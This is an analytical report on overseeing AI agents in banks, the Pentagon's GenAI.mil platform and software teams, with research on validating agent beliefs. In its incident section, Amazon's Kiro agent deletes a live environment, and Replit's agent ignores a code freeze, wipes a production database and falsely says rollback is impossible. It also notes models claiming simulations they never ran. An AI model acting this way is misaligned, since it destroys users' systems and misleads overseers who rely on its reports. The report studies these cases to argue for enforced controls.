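JPMorgan Chase also gives employees AI through an internal platform, LLM Suite, which it introduced in 2024. The platform is a portal to language models from outside suppliers, so it also lets the bank approve models and data rules centrally. In the simplest use, an employee asks a question and reads the answer, and any mistake reaches that person first. Once a bank connects the models to its own systems and lets them act, the approval problem becomes much more like BNY's. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) reports that large US banks have begun to give agents operational jobs.

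Goldman Sachs had encouraged bankers and traders to build their own applications, but by November 2026 it was limiting AI coding tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists, citing productivity and risk management. Deutsche Bank gives more than 15,000 developers coding assistants and holds the developers responsible for the code they submit. The Japanese bank MUFG built its own alternative to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

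Goldman and BNY are partly dealing with different tools, though PYMNTS presents them as opposites. A coding tool produces software that may run anywhere its author can install it, outside the limits of a platform like Eliza. A bank could reasonably let everyone build agents on a closed platform and let only engineers use coding tools. Goldman's choice reduces the number of builders and makes each one more likely to be able to judge the risks. The bank still needs to monitor what they build, because an engineer's agent can expand beyond its original purpose as easily as a banker's.

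## The Pentagon: 103,000 agents under one security authorization

BNY offers its agent builder to nearly 50,000 employees. In March 2026, the US Defense Department, which the current administration calls the Department of War, offered one to about three million people. The department had approved the platform's security, but nobody has described a review of each agent.

The builder, Agent Designer, is part of GenAI.mil, a website that the department launched in December 2025 to give military personnel, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI models. Google, which supplies the builder, announced it in *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026). Users describe a task in ordinary language and need no programming skills. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, the agents can carry out multi-step tasks, draw on various data sources and "be shared with teams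 for immediate deployment".

Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, expected users to build a handful of agents. They built more than 40,000 in the first week, according to Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google. By mid-April, less than five weeks after the launch, they had built over 103,000 agents and used them in 1.1 million sessions, an official said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*. A session is one use of one agent by one person. Some of the most popular agents draft after-action reports, which record an operation's lessons, or estimates of what a planned operation will require.

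The platform has grown since then, but officials' figures for its users are hard to reconcile. In June, technology chief Emil Michael said 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that in September another senior official said 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil at least once, about 500,000 of them nearly every day. Yet the headline of Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gives a higher figure for a single week. Counts of agents are also rough. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2026), reported "hundreds of thousands" in June, and the undated page sponsored by Google gives more than half a million.

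GenAI.mil started with Google's Gemini models. The department added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The ChatGPT version lets users make custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot with their own instructions and files, so the platform now has more than one way to build an assistant. The department also plans to put advanced models on its secret and top-secret networks.

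### How an authorization to operate works

An authorization to operate (ATO) is a US government official's formal acceptance of the security risk of running a system. The usual process has five parts:

- **System boundary.** The system's owner lists the hardware, software and connections that belong to it. For an agent platform, these would include the cloud servers, the login system and the builder.
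- **Documentation.** The owner writes a security plan that explains how the system controls access, encrypts data, keeps logs and responds to attacks.
- **Control assessment.** Assessors test whether these controls work. They might log in as one user and try to open another user's files. The owner then has to fix any weaknesses by set dates.
- **Decision.** A senior official reads the evidence and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This official is accountable for the decision and can attach conditions or refuse.
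- **Renewal.** An authorization traditionally lasts up to three years, and a major change to the system can require a new assessment sooner. Under continuous authorization, the official relies on constant monitoring instead of a fixed expiry date.

The security authorization is much like a bank's approval of a credit-scoring model, with an owner, independent testers and someone who accepts the remaining risk. But a bank's committee approves one model for one use, whereas the Pentagon's official accepted the security risk of a platform on which people can build any number of agents. A new agent doesn't normally change the system boundary, so it doesn't need a new authorization, just as a company doesn't approve Excel again for each new spreadsheet.

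The agents are authorized at Impact Level 5. The department assigns impact levels to cloud services based on how sensitive the data are. Level 5 is the highest for unclassified data and covers material that the government restricts but does not classify, such as technical drawings of military equipment. The level does not measure how accurate an AI model is.

GenAI.mil's own rules are narrower. *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research* (Olness, 2026), a briefing for the department's technical staff, lists personal information, health records and classified data as strictly prohibited. But Google suggests using agents to draft award submissions for employees, which normally name the employee and describe their work. A user could easily break the rule by following Google's suggestion. The briefing does not explain whether the platform blocks such text or relies on users to leave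 it out. APRA stressed this difference between a technical restriction and a policy in Australia.

### What the security tests leave out

At Tinker Air Force Base in July, instructors showed how to build an agent that answers questions from a single official document, such as the recently updated fitness standards. Highland (2026) suggests in *Tinker workshop draws overflow crowd as Department of War scales enterprise AI* that such an agent could give everyone in the force the same answer.

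Suppose a sergeant built a fitness agent before the update and shared it with the whole base. The assessors confirmed that the platform keeps strangers out and encrypts the questions. But the agent still has the old document, so it consistently tells people who failed that they passed. The assessors could not have caught this error because the agent did not exist when they tested the platform.

The authorization is therefore good evidence about the platform's logins, storage and logs, but it isn't evidence about an agent's instructions, the age of its documents, the accuracy of its answers or its fitness for a particular job.

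Permissions are partly a security matter, and the platform helps with that part. According to Olness, users can connect their agents to the War Data Platform, which holds live data on logistics, finance, personnel and readiness. Some of the briefing describes plans, so it is hard to tell how many agents do this today. An agent has the same access to the data platform as the person using it, so if an analyst shares an agent with a colleague, the colleague can't use it to see the analyst's restricted data. But the agent's access also grows whenever its user's does, as happened with the complaints agent.

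Access controls help less when the danger comes from combining data. Olness warns that an AI model can quickly turn several unclassified datasets into a classified picture. For example, one dataset might show deliveries of cold-weather clothing, and another might show that mechanics are repairing a particular squadron's aircraft ahead of schedule. Together they could reveal where the squadron is about to go. A clerk with access to both might never compare them, but an agent can do so in seconds every time someone runs it. Olness asks users to exercise "extreme caution", so the control depends on each user's judgment.

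### Could people review every agent?

Over five weeks, 103,000 agents is an average of about 20,600 a week. Spending an hour reviewing each one would take 515 reviewers working 40 hours a week. The first week's 40,000 agents would have needed 1,000 reviewers, and the rest would have needed about 390 over the following four weeks. In an hour, a reviewer could read an agent's instructions and check its data sources, but could not run and read the 300 test cases suggested earlier for a refund agent.

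Much of that effort would be wasted, since it makes little sense to spend an hour on an agent that one person used twice to tidy up meeting notes. The 1.1 million sessions average about eleven per agent, and people probably tried many agents once or twice and then forgot them.

But the average doesn't show which agents matter. According to Breaking Defense, a popular agent may have thousands of sessions with thousands of different users in a week. Suppose 100 agents had 5,000 sessions each. They would account for 500,000 of the 1.1 million sessions, and the other 102,900 agents would average fewer than six each. The overall average would still be about eleven, but a mistake in one of the 100 could mislead thousands of people.

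The platform can measure an agent's reach automatically, but some risky agents have only one user. Olness imagines an agent that checks a contractor's proposal against a military standard and looks up how often the contractor's parts have failed. The briefing warns that AI may draw false connections from such data, for example by blaming a standard for failures that a supply problem caused. A contractor could lose a sale because of an error like this in a single session.

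The department could instead assign each agent a tier based on its data, permissions or reach, whichever poses the greatest risk. The agents below are illustrative.

| Agent | Data | Permissions | Reach | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting-notes agent | Routine notes | Reads uploaded files | One person | Low |
| Fitness-standards agent | One official document | Reads that document | Thousands | Medium |
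| Proposal checker | Contractors' bids and failure records | Queries live databases | One person | High |
| Agent that answers other units' requests | Restricted logistics data | Queries databases and sends email | Dozens | High |

Suppose 95% of new agents are in the low tier and get only automatic checks, 4.5% are in the medium tier and get an hour's review, and 0.5% are in the high tier and get 40 hours of testing. In an average week, the medium tier would take 927 hours and the 103 agents in the high tier would take 4,120. The department would need about 126 reviewers instead of 515. This reduction depends on the high tier staying small. If 2% of agents belonged there, the department would need about 435 reviewers.

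As at BNY, agents can outgrow their tiers, so a simple rule could send an agent to review when it reaches 100 users. Updates to the underlying models are a bigger problem. Spending one hour on each of half a million agents after an update would take about 250 people a full year, so the department would have to limit retesting to the high tier and a sample of the others.

### Officials' defence of the approach

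Officials told Breaking Defense they had plenty of safeguards. One said the Level 5 authorization showed that the system "meets rigorous security controls" and that the department maintains it within clear operational boundaries. That response addresses concerns about hackers or leaks, but the fitness agent could stay within every boundary and still give the wrong answer.

Robert Malpass, a deputy chief digital and AI officer, praised a test team working on the safety and reliability of workflows that use AI. Breaking Defense does not report how many agents the team has tested. CDAO has begun to release ready-made agents, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*. The team could do a lot of good without testing most agents, because one careful test of a ready-made agent could protect thousands of users.

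The department also relies on people to review what agents draft. Olness recommends checking quotations against the original document and data against their source, and having a colleague review any analysis before anyone uses it to judge a contractor. These checks are sound, but they take time, and many people turn to agents because they are short of time. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said in a conference talk reported by DefenseScoop that the department had lost good people to a resignation programme, the conflict with Iran had added work, and staff were under pressure to use GenAI.mil.

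Glassman told one short-handed team to use the platform for a report that Congress had required. A week later, the team called the result its best report in five years, though it was judging its own work. Congress required about 1,400 reports from the department in 2020, up from 500 in 2000 (Fortune, 2026), so other teams will be tempted to do the same. An error in one of these reports could mislead the people who fund and oversee the department.

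Andrew Mapes, another senior CDAO official, argued that delay is also dangerous because adversaries could overtake a military that needs five to ten years to adopt a new technology. This is a strong argument against the department's traditional pace of buying equipment, but a much weaker one against spending a week reviewing an agent that evaluates contractors.

The department already accepts delays for platform security. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join GenAI.mil in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It arrived about eight weeks later, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes as months of security testing. By contrast, a user can build an agent on an approved model in minutes and share it immediately.

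### An oversight office with seven vacancies

Someone would have to decide each agent's tier and what each tier requires. The natural candidate is CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which works to make the department's AI safe and trustworthy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this work in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division had filled only three of its ten authorized positions in February 2026, a month before Agent Designer opened.

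CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. The council that coordinates responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because its members were busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. It still has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets. In April 2026, the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI. The department agreed to GAO's recommendations to write a charter and address the staff shortage.

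Reviewing agents one by one was never the division's job, and even ten people could not do it. The vacancies matter more for its work on the rules that everyone else would follow. Three people could write a tiering policy, but they would struggle to train the military services to use it, check the results and revise it whenever a supplier changed a model.

The division is also less independent than a bank's second line. CDAO officials told GAO that the division's task was to speed up AI adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring. It belongs to the office that runs and promotes GenAI.mil, so an employee who wants to block a popular agent may have to persuade people whose success depends on getting more staff to use agents. In August 2025, the department moved that office under its research and engineering chief, and Mapes told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026*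 (2026) that the change helps it work faster.

GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's outputs, and three did not know whether anyone would. Four had not identified the operational risks. GAO cautioned that ten projects can't represent the department, and it ran the survey in the summer of 2025, before GenAI.mil existed. Still, organisations had chosen to report on these projects, which ought to be easier to monitor than an agent that one person built quickly.

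### No full list and no reported harm

US federal agencies generally have to publish an inventory of their AI uses, but the Defense Department is exempt, according to another GAO report. The department's own count in February 2026 was 378 reported AI use cases, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. A use case is a specific situation in which someone uses AI, so it is unclear whether GenAI.mil would be one entry or each agent would need its own. If every agent counted, the list would have grown more than 270-fold in the first five weeks of Agent Designer.

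The platform would be a better place to keep an inventory, since it already counts agents and sessions. The department could require each builder to enter a purpose and a named owner, and the software could add the data sources, permissions and number of users. It could also prompt owners every few months to confirm that they still need their agents, and switch off any agent whose owner has left.

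Breaking Defense and DefenseScoop report no harm from agents built on GenAI.mil. The failures Breaking Defense describes, including an outage at Amazon, happened elsewhere. But harm from a drafting agent would be hard to recognise. If an officer signs an estimate that understates the fuel an operation needs, an investigator may blame the officer and never learn that an agent supplied the figure. If one session in 10,000 had produced a serious error that nobody caught, there would have been about 110 such errors by mid-April.

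## Amazon and Replit: two coding-agent incidents and the rules on changes

Harm is easier to trace when an agent works on software, because companies log most changes to their systems and customers notice when a website stops working. In two well-known incidents in 2025, coding agents, which write and run software, deleted systems or data that people were using. The first was in July at Replit, whose customers build apps by describing them to an agent. The second was in December at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business.

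### How change control works

Software companies have long had rules for how an alteration reaches production, the live system that customers use. Suppose an engineer at an online shop wants to change how the checkout page calculates delivery dates. Under ordinary change control, the change goes through five steps:

1. **Proposed change.** The engineer edits a copy of the code and submits the edit with an explanation. The live site stays as it was.
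2. **Peer review.** A colleague reads the edit and looks for mistakes.
3. **Separation of duties.** The engineer can't release the change alone. In a strict system, the software refuses to release it until a second person has approved it.
4. **Staged release.** The shop gives the new version to 1% of customers and watches for errors before going further.
5. **Rollback.** If something goes wrong, the shop restores the previous version.

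If the shop takes 100,000 orders an hour and a faulty change blocks every order for ten minutes, it loses about 16,700 orders. Releasing the change to only 1% of customers would reduce the loss to about 167.

Rollback works less well for data than for code. If someone deletes a shop's order database at 3 p.m. and the last backup ran at midnight, the shop loses fifteen hours of orders even if the restore works perfectly.

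A coding agent needs both validation, to determine whether the tool is fit for use, and change control, to decide whether a particular change should go ahead. A company can test the agent in advance, but the agent then produces new changes that nobody has tested.

### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system that customers use to track their cloud spending. The Financial Times reported the incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. An environment is the servers, settings and software in which a program runs. Deleting and rebuilding one is a normal way to fix a broken test system, but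 customers of a live system have to wait until the rebuild is finished.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the disruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had inquired about it. The region was in mainland China. Amazon also said it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

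The two accounts overlap a good deal. In its statement, Amazon did not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and both Amazon and the newspaper's sources described a problem with access. Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The sources said AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions, and that the engineer did not need the second approval AWS would normally require. Amazon and the sources disagree mainly about whether the agent's choice counts as a cause.

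They also disagree about a second outage, which the newspaper's sources linked to Amazon Q Developer, an older AI assistant. Amazon first said this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

By default, Kiro asks for authorization before it acts, but a senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention". It is still unclear whether the engineer turned the requests off or approved the deletion without thinking it through. In the first case, no one was approving each action, and in the second, the approval was ineffective.

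By the newspaper's account, a second person's approval was clearly missing, and the engineer's role had broader permissions than Amazon believed. A validation report on Kiro would probably not have caught either problem. Validators could have confirmed that Kiro asks for permission by default, which was true, but would have had no reason to examine the role one engineer would use months later. The agent's choice would also have been hard to catch. If Kiro made such a choice once in 5,000 tasks, a validator who ran 300 tests would have a 94% chance of never seeing it. A regular automated check of which accounts can delete live systems would have had a better chance of preventing the outage.

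AWS responded with safeguards including staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage* points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access. A colleague who approves an engineer's access may never see the commands the engineer's agent runs.

### Did Amazon require sign-off for AI-assisted changes?

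In early March 2026, several outages hit Amazon's shopping site, which is separate from AWS. In the two largest, Amazon lost 120,000 orders on March 2, when customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and 6.3 million orders on March 5, according to NDTV, which cited a Business Insider report on internal documents.

The Financial Times then reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied any such requirement. In a published correction, Amazon said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The newsletter Last Week in AWS was sarcastic about the distinction between bad code and bad advice.

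The Financial Times also saw two versions of a document for the meeting where managers discussed the outages. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents since the third quarter of 2025, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The deleted reference shows that someone at Amazon had at least suspected a link, but it doesn't show that the link was real, because people also remove guesses from drafts after checking them.

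The internal documents describe a broader measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. For each change, engineers had to get two people to review it, had to document it in an internal tool and had to pass automated checks. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both the reset and Amazon's denial of a blanket sign-off rule. The reset and the denial are compatible if the reset applied to important systems regardless of which tools an engineer used.

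A rule based on the list of 335 systems is also better than one based on whether a change is "AI-assisted". Engineers use AI for so much of their work that the term could soon describe nearly every change, and someone in a hurry could leave out any mention of AI. Checking whether a system is on the list is much easier. Like the OCC's framework, the list gives more weight to the consequences of a failure than to the technology.

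Such a rule takes a lot of engineers' time, though. If each of the 335 systems had ten changes a week and each reviewer spent half an hour on a change, two reviewers per change would take 3,350 hours a week, the full-time work of about 84 engineers. If AI tools doubled the number of changes, reviewing them would take about 168 engineers.

The March 5 outage is the clearest case of a control that was not enforced. Amazon had a formal process for documenting and approving changes, but someone released a change without using it. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* lists bypassed authorization among the causes that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, identified. Software that blocked unapproved releases would have stopped the change, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

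In the wiki incident, by contrast, the AI tool only gave advice and a person acted on it, so tighter permissions for the tool would not have helped. Amazon said its systems had let the error have a broader impact than it should have, which suggests that a staged release or similar limit was missing or failed. A validator might have noticed that the tool relied on old wiki pages, but other pages would have gone out of date after the validation.

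### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit and posting about his progress on X. He had told the agent to freeze the code and change nothing without his permission. But the agent ran a command that wiped the app's production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

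When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" after its database queries came back empty. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible but inaccurate account of an action. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. After an agent causes damage, the user should get information about backups from the platform itself rather than from the agent.

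The freeze failed because it was only a text instruction to the agent. A language model processes an instruction along with everything else in the conversation, such as code, error messages and earlier requests, so the instruction makes a forbidden action less likely but not impossible. The database never received the instruction. It confirmed that the agent's login had permission to alter the data and ran the command. A read-only login would have blocked the command, however the agent had interpreted the freeze.

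LegalZoom, an online legal-services company, applies this principle to an agent of its own. Its engineers argue that instructions in a prompt "are not a security boundary", so they removed the agent's tools for changing records. The agent can only propose a change. A person approves the proposal in a chat channel, and a separate program carries it out.

Replit lacked a control separating the development database from the production database. Nothing enforced the freeze, and Lemkin complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce it. Here a validation report could well have caught the missing separation. Instead of running thousands of tests, a validator could have asked whether the agent that builds the app can also write to the live database. But Lemkin was a self-service customer with no validator, so Replit would have had to ask the question itself.

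Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Over the following weekend, the company began to separate development and production databases automatically. It also started work on staging environments, where users can test a change before release, and on a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing the code.

Separation does not remove all the danger, because a finished change could still contain a command that deletes data when it reaches production. But that deletion would be part of a release, which someone can review first, rather than a side effect of the agent's work in development.

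### Were these ordinary access failures?

Earlier AWS outages give some support to Amazon's argument that the December outage was an ordinary failure. King (2017), in *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week*, reported that a typo caused a major AWS outage that year. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software for a 15-hour outage in October 2025, which disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and other services. That outage was far more serious than the Kiro incident. The remedies are also old, since companies were separating test systems from live ones long before language models existed. Neither agent could have deleted anything without permission to do so.

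But the agents did more than speed up a human mistake. A typo makes a computer do something its user did not intend, whereas Kiro, according to the Financial Times, chose deletion as the solution. An engineer could hold the same excessive permissions for years and never consider deleting a live system. Companies rely on this restraint when they give trusted employees broad access, but an agent with the same access may not show it. The difference is even greater at Replit, where a human contractor told to change nothing would very probably have stopped.

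Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To settle the question, it would have to publish the number of failures per thousand changes, with and without AI, on comparable systems. Even if the rates were equal, AI tools could still cause more outages if they increased the number of changes. At one serious failure per 10,000 changes, a company that goes from 20,000 changes a month to 60,000 can expect six serious failures a month instead of two.

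Managers can add to the pressure. Amazon had set a goal that 80% of its developers use AI for coding at least once a week, according to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*. Such a target gives people a reason to hand work to an agent even when the job doesn't suit one. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that by November 2026, Amazon had revised its guidelines for engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI engineers use.

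Excessive access therefore explains how the agents were able to do the damage, but access rules written for people may not be good enough for agents. A role that is safe for an experienced engineer may be too broad for an agent that the engineer starts.

### How often people approve each step

Amazon's defence of Kiro relies partly on its default setting, which keeps a human in the loop. Anthropic's February 2026 study of its own coding agent, Claude Code, suggests that many users do not keep such a setting. Claude Code also requires approval of each action by default, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the Greek Courier's repost of Anthropic's text. Yet new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development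 but barely exist anywhere else*.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, according to a summary of the study on the site jc-aiwiki. They seem to be moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in, as the employee with the complaints agent did. That can work well when an agent spends half an hour going in the wrong direction, but it is little use against a command that deletes a database in a second.

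When people do get requests, they approve nearly all of them. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an approval rate of 93%. This could mean nearly all the requests were harmless, or people had stopped reading them. A company could find out by inserting some dangerous requests in a test environment and counting how many its engineers reject.

The figures cover all kinds of coding, including work on a local copy of the code, where skipping approvals is often reasonable, so they don't show how often people skip them on live systems. But a company that requires a person to approve every action shouldn't assume that this happens, particularly among its most experienced users. To enforce the policy, it has to lock the setting centrally.

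It could also ask for fewer approvals. The AWS team that runs Kiro's servers uses an agent to investigate alarms and gives it read-only access to AWS accounts. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data and notes that the rest can be held until they pass a check. At 20 seconds per approval, a person would need more than five and a half hours to approve 1,000 calls one by one, but about ten minutes to approve only the 31 that do more than read. A bank would also need to require approval for some reads, such as any search of the files on suspected money laundering.

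## Research proposals for validating and tracking agents

Access limits and approvals restrict what an agent can do, but they don't show whether it judges well within those limits or whether a fault in one agent will spread to others. Three papers from 2026 propose ways for a bank to find out. The first tests an agent's beliefs separately from its actions, the second maps how agents depend on one another, and the third sets out a standard record of what an agent may do and how well it has been tested.

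### Testing beliefs separately from actions

An agent can get good results for bad reasons. A trading agent may make money because it understood the market or because prices happened to rise. Dixon (2026), in *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*, therefore treats an agent as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of acting on incomplete information. This splits each decision into parts that a validator can examine one at a time:

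- **Hidden state:** the true condition of the world, which the agent can't see, such as whether the market is calm or stressed.
- **Observation:** what the agent can see, such as today's prices.
- **Belief:** the probability the agent gives to each possible hidden state.
- **Forecast:** what the agent expects to happen next, such as the return on each share.
- **Action:** what the agent does, such as selling shares.
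- **Utility:** a score for how well the result serves the agent's owner, such as the return minus a penalty for risk.

Belief gets the most attention because of an established theorem. If an agent's belief is correct, it needs nothing else from its history to choose the best action. The correct belief follows from Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = [Z(o, s′) × Σₛ T(s, s′) b(s)] ÷ Σᵣ [Z(o, r) × Σₛ T(s, r) b(s)]

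Here b(s) is the old belief in state s, T(s, s′) is the probability that the world moves from s to s′, and Z(o, s′) is the probability of seeing observation o if the new state is s′. The denominator adds up the same product for every possible state r, so that the new beliefs sum to 1.

Suppose the market has only two states, and yesterday the agent gave stress a probability of 0.125. A stressed market stays stressed with probability 0.9, and a calm one becomes stressed with probability 0.1. Before today's prices arrive, the belief in stress should be 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.1 = 0.2. Then prices fall sharply. A large fall has probability 0.6 in a stressed market and 0.1 in a calm one, so the new belief should be:

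(0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.12 ÷ 0.20 = 0.6

The validator gives the agent the same facts, asks for its probability of stress and compares the answer with the correct one, 0.6. The validator can infer the likely cause of an error from the wrong answer. An agent that answers 0.86 has probably ignored the starting belief of 0.2, because 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.86. An agent that answers 0.2 has ignored the fall in prices.

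The validator then looks at the action. Suppose the correct probability of stress is 0.6 and the bank's rule is to sell when the agent's estimate exceeds 0.7. An agent that answers 0.86 and sells has applied the rule correctly to a wrong estimate, while one that answers 0.6 and sells has broken the rule despite estimating correctly. The two errors need different fixes, but checking only the trades would not distinguish them.

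### Can language models update beliefs correctly?

The comparison is useful only if a language model can do this kind of reasoning. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared several models' answers with exact Bayesian answers in an invented game about classifying proteins. Models that had to answer immediately did badly. Newer models that were allowed to reason first gave almost exact answers on simple cases, but on harder cases Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro needed to run code. Models that couldn't run code sometimes reported the results of simulations they had never run, so a validator should check an agent's logs as well as its answers.

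Filbry and colleagues also asked models for probabilities of related events. The stronger models were mostly consistent within one conversation, but across separate conversations, more than half of the sets of answers broke basic rules of probability for almost every model and rule. An agent that starts a new session each morning may therefore contradict its estimate from the day before, unless the bank saves that estimate and includes it in the new session. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models can update in a roughly Bayesian way but get worse at it as an interaction goes on, so long sessions are a problem too.

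Even with a capable model, a validator can calculate the correct belief only when the probabilities are known. Nobody knows how likely a particular news article is in a stressed market, so in the case study Dixon compared the agent's beliefs with what markets did next.

### The portfolio case study

The agent managed a simulated portfolio of shares in seven large US companies, a gold fund and a fund of long-term US government bonds, using market data from June 2024 to June 2026. Once a month, an OpenAI model received market and economic data along with its previous estimates, and estimated the probabilities of five states of the economy. Other software turned these probabilities into forecasts and chose the holdings.

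Dixon labelled each of the 18 monthly decision periods with one of the five states, based on the returns that followed. Dixon then used a coverage test to compare how often each state occurred with how often the agent's average belief implied it would occur. The p-value is roughly the probability of a gap at least that large if the average belief were right.

| State | Average belief | Expected periods | Actual periods | p-value |
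|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI boom | 7.4% | 1.3 | 5 | 0.001 |
| Soft landing | 7.5% | 1.4 | 4 | 0.018 |
| Inflation shock | 16.5% | 3.0 | 3 | 0.984 |
| Recession | 13.6% | 2.5 | 0 | 0.092 |
| Crisis | 55.0% | 9.9 | 6 | 0.065 |

The agent overestimated the risk of crisis, giving it an average probability of 55% when only a third of the periods were labeled as crises. Dixon describes the inflation result as almost perfect calibration, meaning the probabilities match how often the events happen. But an agent could achieve the same match by answering 16.5% every month without looking at any data.

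The Brier score is a better test because it compares each month's probabilities with that month's outcome. It measures squared error, so lower is better. The paper's five scores add up to 0.957. Giving each state 20% every month would have scored 0.80, so the agent's beliefs were less accurate than an even guess when judged against the paper's own labels.

The portfolio still did well. Its Sharpe ratio, which measures return per unit of volatility, was 1.68, against 1.26 for a portfolio that held equal amounts of every asset. Its worst fall was 7.8%, against 11.8%. The equal portfolio grew faster, at 23.1% a year against 15.9%, but the agent had the highest utility because the formula penalised volatility. A plausible explanation is that the agent overestimated the risk of a crisis and so invested cautiously, which the formula rewarded. A bank that looked only at performance would have missed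 the overestimate, which is a good reason to test beliefs separately.

Dixon draws a more favourable conclusion from an ablation study, which removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. A version that used only past returns had a Sharpe ratio of 1.43. Adding market signals raised it to 1.60, and adding the agent's beliefs raised it to 1.68. Feeding economic data directly into the forecasts instead reduced it to 1.46. The gain from beliefs is small for a test of only a year and a half. An estimated Sharpe ratio is typically off by about 0.8 over that period, although the error in the difference between two similar portfolios is smaller.

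The sensitivity tests changed risk aversion, the weight on the agent's views, and how strongly the software discounted past returns. The Sharpe ratio stayed between 1.58 and 1.75, and utility between 0.128 and 0.152. The tests did not change the prompt, the language model or the list of states, which a validator of an agent would most want to vary.

An independent validator would also ask why the equal portfolio and a "risk parity" portfolio have identical results to four decimal places, when risk parity normally holds less of the more volatile assets. Two years of data with a one-year lookback allow about 12 monthly decisions, not 18, so the early decisions may have used a shorter history. If the language model's training data ran past June 2024, it may also have included information about how some of those months turned out. Dixon reasonably presents the study as a proof of concept and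 the belief tests as exploratory.

### Moving the belief update outside the model

A companion paper, *Belief at Risk* (Dixon, 2026), gives the language model a smaller role. The model reads the evidence and supplies probabilities, which ordinary software combines with the previous belief. The new belief in each state is proportional to q^η × p, where q is the model's probability, p is the previous belief, and η is a number from 0 to 1 that reflects how much the bank trusts the model. In the two-state example, if the model assigns stress a probability of 0.86, the belief in stress becomes 0.6 when η is 1 and 0.38 when η is 0.5.

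The validator can check this formula exactly and log every belief. But the software may count the same information twice. If the model's correct output of 0.6 already takes into account the earlier belief of 0.2, the software applies that belief again and lowers the result to 0.27.

Dixon also proposes a single risk score that multiplies the agent's uncertainty by a term for sudden changes of belief and by the size of likely losses. An agent that is completely certain therefore scores zero, even if it is completely wrong. Dixon warns that a confident agent with a wrong view of the world can be high risk, so a bank shouldn't use this score alone.

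### Agents with open-ended tasks

Dixon considers the method equally suitable for office assistants, procurement agents and other systems. There is little evidence for this, because the portfolio agent had a fixed list of five states and the complaints agent has no such list. A customer who writes to the bank may be angry about a fee, recently bereaved, short of money, trying to trick the agent, or several of these at once.

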